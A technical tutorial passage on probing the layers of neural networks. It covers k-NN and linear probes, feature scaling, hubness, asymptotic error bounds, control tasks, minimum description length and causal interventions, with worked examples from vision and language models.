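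| Neighbour's label | Similarity | Relative vote at $\tau = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| Husky | 0.76 | 0.565 |
| Wolf | 0.62 | 0.076 |
| Wolf | 0.60 | 0.057 |
| Wolf | 0.58 | 0.043 |

An unweighted vote gives wolf, by three to two. The weighted vote gives husky, by 1.565 to 0.177. The second husky's vote, for example, is $\exp((0.76-0.80)/0.07) = 0.565$ times the first's. Raising the temperature makes the neighbours' votes more equal, and above about 0.45 wolf wins. At a very high temperature the result is the same as the unweighted vote, and at a very low one only the nearest neighbour counts.

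The spread of similarities changes from layer to layer, so the same temperature can weight the votes very differently. If the neighbours at one layer have similarities between 0.95 and 0.99, the largest vote at $\tau = 0.07$ is only 1.8 times the smallest, and the vote is nearly unweighted. If they lie between 0.40 and 0.80 at another layer, the largest vote is about 300 times the smallest, which is close to a one-neighbour rule. Wu and colleagues had a reason to use 0.07 at the output, where training had shaped the similarities at that temperature, but that reason doesn't apply to a middle layer. Computing the unweighted vote as well takes little extra time and shows whether the same layer still scores highest.

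### Choosing k

A small $k$ makes the vote noisy, and a large one brings in inputs that have little in common with the test input. The number of labels per class also limits $k$. ImageNet has about 1,280 labelled images per class, so $k = 200$ is reasonable there. With 1% of those labels, each class has about 13 images, so at least 187 of the 200 neighbours must come from other classes. The right class can still win if the wrong votes are scattered over many classes or carry little weight, but a sweep with few labels usually needs a smaller $k$.

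When labels are plentiful, the choice of $k$ may hardly matter. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) used k-NN probes throughout VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Switching $k$ among 3, 10 and 30 changed the probes' accuracies about as much as retraining the network from a different random start.

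### Feature scale and dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same neighbours when all vectors are scaled to length one, because then $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2a^\top b$. Without this normalisation, Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' lengths, so the two measures can give different neighbours.

Neither measure accounts for which features are relevant to the label. Suppose one feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and a hundred unrelated features each have a standard deviation of 10. The class contributes 4 to the squared distance between a cat and a dog, while the unrelated features contribute about 20,000, varying by a few thousand from pair to pair. The k-NN probe will do little better than chance, but a linear probe can put all its weight on the one useful feature.

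Something similar happens in real language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, its variant RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four text models with 12 layers and 768 features. They split the cosine similarity of two vectors into one term per feature,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. At layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single feature supplied at least 99% of the average similarity.

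A feature with a large constant value could do that, since it would add a constant to every similarity, but it might leave the order of the neighbours mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top feature, recomputed all the similarities and correlated them with the originals. The table gives the squared correlation. A value near 1 means that the other 767 features largely determine which pairs are more similar than others, and a value near 0 means that the removed feature does.

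| Model | Embedding (layer 0) | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa | 0.810 | 0.591 | 0.566 |
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| XLNet | 0.999 | 0.124 | 0.028 |

Removing one feature seems to affect GPT-2 little, but removing three lowers its figure at layer 12 to 0.232. In all four models the problem is much worse near the output than at the embedding. A k-NN depth curve could therefore fall in the last layers because one to five features dominate the distances, even though the useful features are still present. When the researchers set single features to zero inside the models, the features that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. The dominant features correlated instead with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

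These measurements are for single tokens. Averaging over a whole text should dilute differences in position, but a large value shared by all tokens survives averaging untouched. Such a value does two things to a k-NN probe. Let every vector have the same large value $c$ in one feature, and let $u$ and $v$ be the remaining features of two inputs. Then, approximately,

$$\cos \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{2c^2}.$$

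All similarities are just below 1, so at a fixed temperature the neighbours' votes have nearly equal weight. The ranking also changes from cosine similarity to Euclidean distance between the remaining features.

Image models have features like this too. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a few features in its models have very large values that are consistent across patches and images. These features persist across layers, grow with depth and are largest at the output, where the learned final normalisation scales them down. A k-NN probe that reads the residual stream before the final normalisation, the default recommended earlier, therefore uses them without that scaling. When DINOv3's developers used features from intermediate layers, they applied batch normalisation, which centres and rescales each feature.

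Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean to remove a shared value, and divides by its standard deviation to stop high-variance features from dominating the choice of neighbours. A later section gives its measured effect. Patch vectors in DINOv3 also have channels that track a patch's position, and *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) reports that the variance of these channels persists to the final output. Mean pooling should cancel most of that variance, because images of the same size have patches at the same positions.

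### Hubs

Some labelled inputs are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Let $O_k(x)$ be the number of points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $O_k$ is $k$, because each point has exactly $k$ neighbours, but in high dimensions the counts become very uneven. A hub is a point with an unusually high count, and an antihub is a point with a count of zero. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for this problem, notes that hubs can spread their class labels too widely while the information in antihubs is lost. In a k-NN probe, a mislabelled hub can therefore cause many wrong predictions.

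Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain hubs with the example of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In many dimensions, two random points are almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so by Pythagoras

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \approx \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2.$$

A point with a slightly smaller $\lVert x\rVert$ is therefore slightly closer to almost every other point, so it becomes a hub. Removing it doesn't help, because the next most central point becomes a hub instead.

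High dimension alone does not produce hubs, since points spread uniformly over a sphere have none in any number of dimensions. Salvy and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute hubs to uneven density, because a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where points are more crowded. Step 2 of the algorithm puts all activations on a sphere but does not spread them evenly. Salvy and colleagues found hubs in the embedding spaces that researchers use to evaluate generative models, and projecting the points onto a sphere did not remove them.

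Hubs can be detected by computing $O_k$ for every labelled point at each layer and reporting the largest counts and the share of zeros. If accuracy drops at a layer where either figure jumps, the layer's geometry may be the cause. One remedy is to rescale distances according to how crowded each point's surroundings are. If $\mu_i$ is the average distance from labelled point $i$ to its own nearest neighbours, ranking the labelled points by $d(x, x_i)/\sqrt{\mu_i}$ instead of $d(x,x_i)$ makes points in crowded regions rank lower. Salvy and colleagues report that repeating such a correction until all the $\mu_i$ are equal reduced hubs more than any other method they compared, on all 17 pairs of dataset and embedding. A corrected probe no longer measures the layer's original distances, so the corrected and uncorrected curves are both worth showing.

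### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension $D$ of a layer's activations is the number of directions in which they vary, which may be far smaller than the number of features. If the share of points within distance $r$ of an input grows as $r^D$, the $k$th nearest of $n$ labelled inputs lies at a distance proportional to $(k/n)^{1/D}$. Halving that distance with $k$ fixed takes $2^D$ times as many labelled inputs, which is 32 times as many for $D = 5$ and about a million times as many for $D = 20$.

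Distances also become more similar as dimension rises. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20. A little noise can then change which point is nearest. According to Salvy and colleagues, hubs also depend on the intrinsic dimension, so compressing the vectors to fewer features doesn't remove the hubs unless it also discards information.

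With the same number of labelled examples, a k-NN probe finds closer neighbours in a layer with low intrinsic dimension. This helps only if the remaining directions of variation are related to the label. For example, a layer that varied only with a photograph's brightness would have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but be useless for telling dogs from cats.

### What happens with unlimited labels

k-NN accuracy has a known theoretical limit as the number of labelled examples grows. Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let $X$ be the vector that the probe receives at some layer, after pooling and normalisation. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that an input with vector $x$ belongs to class 1. The best possible classifier always picks the more likely class, and its error rate is the Bayes error, $R^* = \mathbb{E}[\min(\eta(X), 1-\eta(X))]$.

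Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited labelled data, the one-neighbour rule makes at most about twice as many errors as this:

$$\text{error} \to \mathbb{E}[2\eta(X)(1-\eta(X))] \le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

As data accumulate, the nearest neighbour gets so close to the test input that both have nearly the same $\eta$. Their labels are then like two tosses of the same biased coin, which differ with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. The inequality follows because $2r(1-r)$ is a concave function of $r = \min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average. If the Bayes error is 5%, the one-neighbour rule's error is at most 9.5% in the limit, and if the classes never overlap, it is zero. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two short proofs without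 them.

More neighbours close most of the remaining gap. In *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, Devroye shows that for odd $k$ of at least 5 the limiting error is at most $(1+a_k)R^*$, where

$$a_k = \frac{0.3399\sqrt{k}}{k-3.25}\left(1 + \frac{0.9749}{\sqrt{k-3}}\right).$$

This gives $a_5 \approx 0.73$, $a_{21} \approx 0.11$ and $a_{201} \approx 0.03$. With 21 neighbours and a Bayes error of 10%, the limiting error rate is at most about 11.1%.

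To reach the Bayes error itself, $k$ has to grow with the number of training examples $n$, but more slowly, so that $k \to \infty$ and $k/n \to 0$. The first condition averages out the randomness of individual labels, and the second keeps the neighbourhood shrinking around the test input. Taking $k$ near $\sqrt{n}$ satisfies both. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the error of such a rule converges to the Bayes error for every distribution in Euclidean space, and *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) extended the result to many other spaces. Both results are for unweighted votes, but the weighted vote should behave the same way in the limit, since all $k$ similarities approach 1 and the weights become equal.

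#### The consequence for depth curves

Suppose the vectors at two layers both keep all the information the input contains about the label. Then $\eta$ takes the same value for a given input at both layers, so the Bayes errors are equal. With unlimited labels, the two k-NN scores converge to the same number, even with $k$ fixed, because the limiting error depends only on how $\eta$ is distributed. Any difference between the layers' k-NN scores therefore comes from having a limited number of labels, and the depth curve measures how efficiently the probe uses labels under each layer's distances.

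The earlier example, in which the label is whether two features $a$ and $b$ are equal, shows this on a small scale. With one labelled example per class and $k = 1$, the probe on $(a,b)$ classifies two of the four combinations correctly. At the next layer, which computes the product $ab$, the probe scores 100% with the same two labelled examples. Once all four combinations have a labelled example, both layers score 100%.

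If pooling or a later layer has discarded information about the label, the Bayes errors differ and part of the gap remains however many labels there are. Repeating the sweep with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels can help show whether this has happened. A gap that keeps shrinking suggests a difference in label efficiency, while one that levels off suggests lost information. Neither result is conclusive, because the number of labels is finite.

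Caron and colleagues compared two networks in this way, instead of two layers. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with DINO and ran k-NN probes with different shares of the ImageNet labels. Accuracies are in percent.

| Labels used | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.2 | 61.3 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 59.3 | 69.1 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 67.5 | 74.5 | 7.0 |

Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold halved the gap, to 7 points. This is consistent with much of the transformer's advantage being label efficiency, but the remaining gap is still large, and the two networks may well have retained different information.

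Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's analysis of finite samples shows what makes a layer efficient. The $k$ nearest neighbours of an input fill a region that contains about a fraction $k/n$ of all the data. The vote goes wrong mainly if the mixture of labels changes too much within that region, or if the classes are so evenly mixed that chance decides. When the label mixture changes smoothly, they find that, up to constant factors, the risky inputs are those with

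$$\left|\eta(x) - \tfrac12\right| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the noise from a vote among $k$ labels. In the second, $L$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the label mixture changes as the region grows to include more of the data. If a layer gathers each class into its own cluster, this change is small for most inputs, so few inputs are at risk even when $n$ is modest. The best $k$ grows as $n^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, so it can vary between layers because $\alpha$ can.

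### Where the prediction for each input settles

A depth curve averages over all test inputs, so it doesn't show when probes at two layers have the same accuracy but classify different inputs correctly, as can happen. Baldock and colleagues instead followed individual inputs, using unweighted k-NN probes with $k = 30$ at the input, at a series of layers and after the final softmax.

An input's prediction depth is the first layer at which the probe and all later probes agree with the network's final prediction. If the network classifies an image as a dog, and the probes from layer 0 to layer 5 predict cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, the prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because the probe at layer 2 predicts cat.

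Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three kinds of supervised network on four image datasets, training 250 networks for each combination. The networks tended to learn inputs with a low prediction depth earlier in training and were more likely to classify them correctly. Average depth was lowest for pictures of clothing and highest for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

In one experiment, they gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained VGG16 on the result. k-NN probes at earlier layers assigned many of the mislabelled images to their original class, but probes at later layers increasingly predicted the random labels. Accuracy on the original labels therefore rose and then fell with depth, because the later layers fitted a training target that differed from the label of interest. Self-supervised networks also train on a target that differs from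 the label of interest, though random labels are an extreme case of this mismatch.

For the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted the description "ambiguous unless the label is given", a k-NN probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. This result should be read with some caution. Baldock and colleagues picked these images partly because their predictions settled early when the images were in the training set, where the network had learned their given labels. The selection therefore came close to requiring early neighbours with the right label. Choosing such images also requires their labels, so the result doesn't offer a way to improve predictions on new inputs.

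Prediction depth does not transfer directly to self-supervised networks because they have no final class prediction for the k-NN probes to match. The true label is a better substitute than the last layer's k-NN prediction. If the last layer is worse than a middle one, using its prediction would measure when the probes settle on a worse answer. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true label but decided against it because inputs that the network gets wrong would need a separate rule.

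They used k-NN probes because logistic regression classified the entire training set correctly after the first convolution in VGG16 on CIFAR-10, so it could not show where a training image's prediction settled. They also found that k-NN accuracy was lower just after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, than just before it. Odonnat and colleagues' linear probes on image transformers performed best after the nonlinearity, so the best point within a layer to take features from may depend on both the probe and the network.

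### Memory and computing time for ImageNet

A full sweep of the base-size vision transformer, which has 12 layers, 768 features and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, uses 1.28 million labelled training images and 50,000 test images. Caron and colleagues measured this model at 312 images per second on a V100, a GPU from 2017. At that speed, one pass over all the images takes about 71 minutes and yields the activations of every layer.

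At four bytes per number, the labelled activations take 3.9 gigabytes per layer, or 47 gigabytes for all twelve. Using two bytes per number halves this. The wider feedforward activation usually needs four times the space. Only one layer has to be in memory at a time.

Comparing every test image with every labelled image takes about $4.9 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications per layer. If the code processes many test images at once as a matrix product, a GPU that sustains 5 trillion multiply-adds per second would finish a layer in about 10 seconds and all twelve layers in about 2 minutes, plus the time to find the top $k$. Wu and colleagues reported 20 milliseconds per image on an older GPU, using vectors of 128 features that take up about 600 megabytes for the whole training set. If that time grows in proportion to the number of features, searching one image at a time with 768 features would take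 about 20 hours for twelve layers.

The full table of similarities for one layer would take up 256 gigabytes, so the code should process perhaps 1,000 test images at a time, which needs about 5 gigabytes. It is worth saving the 200 nearest neighbours of each test image with their similarities, which takes about 80 megabytes per layer, because you can then try any smaller $k$ and any temperature without another search. Standardising the features changes the neighbours, so it requires a new search.

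Using a tenth of the labelled images cuts search compute and storage by a factor of ten. But the differences in k-NN accuracy between layers depend on how many labels are available, so the smaller sweep may pick a different best layer from the full one.

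## Fitting a linear probe at each layer

A linear probe has more settings than a k-NN probe, and the effects of most of them depend on the scale and width of the features, which change from layer to layer. If the settings suit some layers better than others, the depth curve partly reflects how well the probe was fitted at each layer.

### The objective and its settings

Take $n$ labelled inputs with pooled activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Regularised multiclass logistic regression finds the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimise

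$$J(W,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(h_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad p_c(h) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top h + b_c)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Many researchers drop the penalty when they have plenty of labels. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) notes that weight decay, the form the penalty takes in gradient descent, generally lowers ImageNet probe accuracy, and sets it to zero. A probe on hundreds of features usually needs a penalty when there are only ten labels per class.

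The objective is convex, so the learning rate would hardly matter if probes were trained to convergence. In practice, ImageNet probes are trained for a fixed time, such as 90 passes through the data in that paper or 12,500 steps in *DINOv2* (2023), so the result depends on how close the probe is to convergence when training stops. *DINOv2* therefore tries 13 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.5. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that lower rates usually worked better for larger DINOv2 models, which suggests that the best rate can easily differ between layers too.

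Standardising the features reduces this dependence. De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026) standardise them in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* to avoid tuning the learning rate for each model, and use 0.005 throughout. Batch normalisation does much the same during training, using the current batch's means and standard deviations.

The main drawback of augmentation is the extra computation. Many ImageNet protocols randomly crop and flip the training images on every pass, so the network has to run again each time. Storing the activations of unaltered images avoids this, and *CanViT* (2026) notes that stored features make an extensive search over settings practical. To keep augmentation, one can instead train all the probes together, since each run of the network produces the activations of every layer. For a base-size vision transformer with 12 layers, trying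 13 learning rates per layer requires 156 linear classifiers. With 1,000 classes, these together add only a few percent to the computation.

### How a shared setting can create a peak

Suppose layers A and B hold the same two features, except that layer B's are ten times smaller. In layer A, the first feature is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus an unrelated quantity of $+2$ or $-2$. The second feature is that quantity alone, so subtracting the second from the first gives the label exactly.

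| Label | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | (3, 2) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| $-1$ | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| $+1$ | (−1, −2) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| $-1$ | (−3, −2) | (−0.3, −0.2) |

With two classes, one weight vector $w$ is enough, and the probe minimises the average of $\log(1+\exp(-y\,(w^\top h+b)))$ plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Fitting both layers with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
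|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | (1.23, −1.08) | (0.45, −0.04) |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |

Layer B's weights would have to be ten times larger than layer A's to produce the same scores, which would make the penalty a hundred times larger. The minimum at layer B instead puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which correlates with the label but doesn't separate the classes. With $\lambda = 0.001$, layer B's weights become (12.3, −10.8) and its accuracy returns to 100%. In general, multiplying all the features by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$.

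If the residual stream grows with depth and the final normalisation then shrinks it, using the same regularisation penalty at every layer constrains the probes most at the early layers and the normalised last layer. Probe accuracy could therefore rise with depth and then drop at the last layer even if every layer's features were equally usable.

Gradient descent has the same problem even without a penalty. At a given learning rate, shrinking the features tenfold makes the probe's scores change a hundred times more slowly, so a probe on layer B would need a hundred times as many steps. DINOv2's learning rates span a factor of 5,000, which can compensate for differences in feature scale of up to about 70-fold.

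Standardisation makes layers A and B identical, but it doesn't remove the correlation between features. In the example, the two standardised features have a correlation of 0.89, so the variance along their difference, which contains most of the information about the label, is 18 times smaller than along their sum. Gradient descent makes correspondingly slower progress in that direction. Layers with strongly correlated features are called badly conditioned, and their probes need longer training or a solver that uses curvature, such as L-BFGS.

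A sweep can guard against these problems as follows:

1. Split the labelled inputs into a training part and a validation part, and use the same split at every layer.
2. Standardise each layer with the training part's means and standard deviations.
3. Fit the probe for a wide range of penalties, such as $10^{-6}$ to $10^{2}$, until the loss stops falling.
4. Choose the penalty with the best validation accuracy separately for each layer. If it lies at the end of the range, extend the range and fit again.
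5. Measure accuracy once on test inputs that played no part in these choices.

Plotting the chosen penalty and the training loss next to the depth curve helps to reveal a layer where the fit failed.

### Feature width and the number of labels

A linear classifier with $d$ features can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position, including a random one. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with $2(d+1)$ points, random two-class labels are separable half the time. This is 1,538 points for 768 features, and 6,146 for the 3,072 features of a feedforward activation. With fewer labelled points than this, we can learn almost nothing about the layer from perfect training accuracy.

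Test accuracy is still meaningful, but it now depends on the penalty as well as the features. A wider layer gives the probe more directions that might help, but also more that fit noise. With few labels, fitting noise can lower accuracy more than the useful directions raise it, so a narrow layer may give higher accuracy with ten labels per class and a wide one with a thousand. Repeating the sweep at several label counts shows whether the most accurate layer changes.

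Early convolutional layers can be extremely wide. Alain and Bengio report that the first layers of Inception v3 have a few million features before pooling, so the weights of one probe can take up several gigabytes. They kept a fixed random subset of the features. Another option is to project every layer onto the same number of random directions, which makes the widths equal but may discard more information from some layers than from others.

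### Why a probe on several layers cannot locate a feature

The DINOv2 protocol trains classifiers on the output of either the last layer or the last four layers concatenated, using the CLS token with or without the average of the patch tokens. With the 13 learning rates, this makes 52 classifiers, and the developers report the one with the highest validation accuracy. This is a sensible way to test what a frozen model can do, apart from the bias of choosing and scoring on the same data, but it doesn't show where in the network a feature is.

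Classifiers on four concatenated layers tend to score best in the search, partly because they have more features and parameters, as *MIM-Refiner* (2024) observes. The paper uses a k-NN probe to evaluate the last layer alone.

A more basic problem is that joining layers can make information usable that isn't usable in any single layer. Suppose an earlier layer contains only the unrelated quantity from the example above, and a later layer contains the label plus that quantity. A linear probe gets 50% on the earlier layer, at most 75% on the later one, and 100% on both together, because it can subtract the unrelated quantity. The residual stream makes such subtractions easy, because each layer's output is the previous layer's output plus an update. The probe's weights don't show which layer has the usable features either, since neighbouring layers are so similar that very different weights can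 give nearly the same scores.

Protocols also differ between models. De Plaen and colleagues concatenate the CLS tokens of the last four layers for their small vision transformer, but the last layer's CLS token and the average of its patch tokens for the base-size one. A difference between the two models' scores therefore reflects both model size and the choice of layers. For a depth curve, each probe should use features from only one layer.

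### Controls for what the probe contributes

#### An untrained network

The simplest control is to run the same sweep on a network with the same architecture and random weights. The gap between the two curves estimates what training added at each layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared linear probes on trained and untrained versions of ELMo, a text model with two recurrent layers on top of an embedding layer. A probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, scored 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2 of the trained model. It scored 96.3% when the recurrent layers were untrained and only the embeddings were trained. So training the recurrent layers added little to the probe's accuracy.

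#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's main proposal was the control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones that a probe can still learn. Each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on new sentences only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

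| Probe on ELMo layer 1 | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the features. Dropout, a popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

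Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for part of speech is more accurate on layer 1 of ELMo than on layer 2, but its selectivity is 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech.

Selectivity, the difference between real-task and control-task accuracy, is hard to use as a score for comparing layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a random model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. A layer that discards word identity gains selectivity even if it represents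 parts of speech no better. Plotting the real and control curves separately is therefore safer than ranking layers by the difference.

Images have no equivalent of a repeated word, so the control has to test for a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that separate successful hidden states from failed ones. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The control probes use the penalty chosen for the real ones. All 50 of the main probes beat the within-position shuffle. For images, one could group photographs by average colour and give each group a random class.

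A probe trained on labels shuffled with no structure at all should score at chance on new inputs. If it doesn't, the test data have probably leaked into training. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for a two-way task averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% on such labels at every layer.

#### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

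$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A layer gets a short code if a probe can learn the task from few examples and ends up accurate. The measure therefore summarises the whole learning curve, while accuracy reports only its last point.

Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers to test ELMo on part-of-speech tagging and the control task. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

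| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but encoding the random labels takes almost twice as many bits. Code length also separates layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy does. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31) and layer 2 with another (97.48 against 97.38), while the ranking by code length stayed the same over five seeds.

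The online code needs about ten fits per layer on growing subsets of the data, which takes little compute when the activations are stored. Fitting problems remain, because a probe on a badly scaled layer will learn slowly and produce a long code.

#### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the restriction on the probe part of the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of classifiers allowed. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $h$ is the lowest expected loss in the family,

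$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right],$$

and the usable information is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$, where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without seeing $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers followed by a softmax, it puts a number on what a linear probe could read with unlimited labels. One can estimate it from the probe's cross-entropy on new inputs.

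Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. In the earlier example with the features $a$ and $b$, it rises from 0 bits to 1 bit when the next layer computes $ab$.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what a layer adds to a baseline such as the embedding. They train one probe on the baseline joined to the layer and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second result from the first. In ELMo, layer 1 beat layer 2 on parts of speech by 0.04 bits in the ordinary comparison (0.20 against 0.16), and by 0.02 bits after conditioning on the embedding (0.22 against 0.20). In the 12-layer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in later layers, but only the part already available in the embedding did. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the trend. A probe result that falls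 with depth can therefore mean that later layers have lost simple input features but kept what the network computed from context.

All these measures still need a reference point when the data change. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor, the score that simple inputs reach, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. In a simulated statistics task, a change in the data lowered a probe's $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the range between floor and ceiling rose from 78% to 82%. Rescaling scores to this range helps when comparing the heights of curves from different datasets, but it cannot move the peak within one sweep, because all layers share the same floor and ceiling.

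### How strong the probe should be

A strong enough classifier can itself compute what the missing layers would have computed. Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

The probe's capacity is part of the measurement and should be reported with the result. Others can check the claim that "layer 8 is best for a linear probe on 768 standardised features with 50 labels per class", whereas "layer 8 is best" is incomplete. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the choice of probe family should come from outside the experiment, as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Someone who plans to put a linear classifier on the features should probe with one, while someone who will train a small network on them has good reason to probe with a small network.

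A weaker probe isn't necessarily a better measure of a layer's features. In the task of identifying which word in a sentence governs another, Hewitt and Liang's closest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. Some of the gain may be memorisation, because the stronger probe's selectivity was slightly negative. After they tuned both probes for selectivity, the near-linear one scored 91.0% and the other 90.5%, though a probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%. If a stronger probe moves the peak to another layer, it is best to show both curves.

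### Features that are decodable but not used

A probe can read a feature that the rest of the network doesn't use. For example, a network trained to fill in missing patches might carry a photograph's brightness through every layer even if later layers don't use it in the form the probe reads. High probe accuracy shows that the feature is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

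One such intervention is nullspace projection. If a two-class probe has weight vector $w$, replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

removes everything that this probe reads. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on $h'$ and measures how much the network's own predictions change, compared with removing a random direction. Where the probe reads a pooled vector, the projection has to be applied to every token.

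Removing one direction is not enough, however, as the full title of *Refit the Probe* states. Other directions may hold the same information, so the network can keep working even if it uses the feature. A better test is to keep fitting a new probe and removing its direction until no probe beats chance. An interchange intervention instead replaces the component along $w$ with its value from an input of the other class, then checks whether the output changes as it would if the network used the feature.

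Conversely, a failed probe does not prove that a layer plays no part in a task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a suitable vector to the activations could make most of the six language models name an object's colour, yet no probe recovered that task from the residual stream. Raw probe accuracy was high, but accuracy on control labels was as high or higher. In one Llama model it was 88.2% on the control labels and 82.4% on the real ones, counting a prediction as correct if the answer was in the top ten.

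None of this is a problem for someone who only wants good features for a classifier, because a feature can help the classifier even if the network doesn't use it.

### Attentive probes

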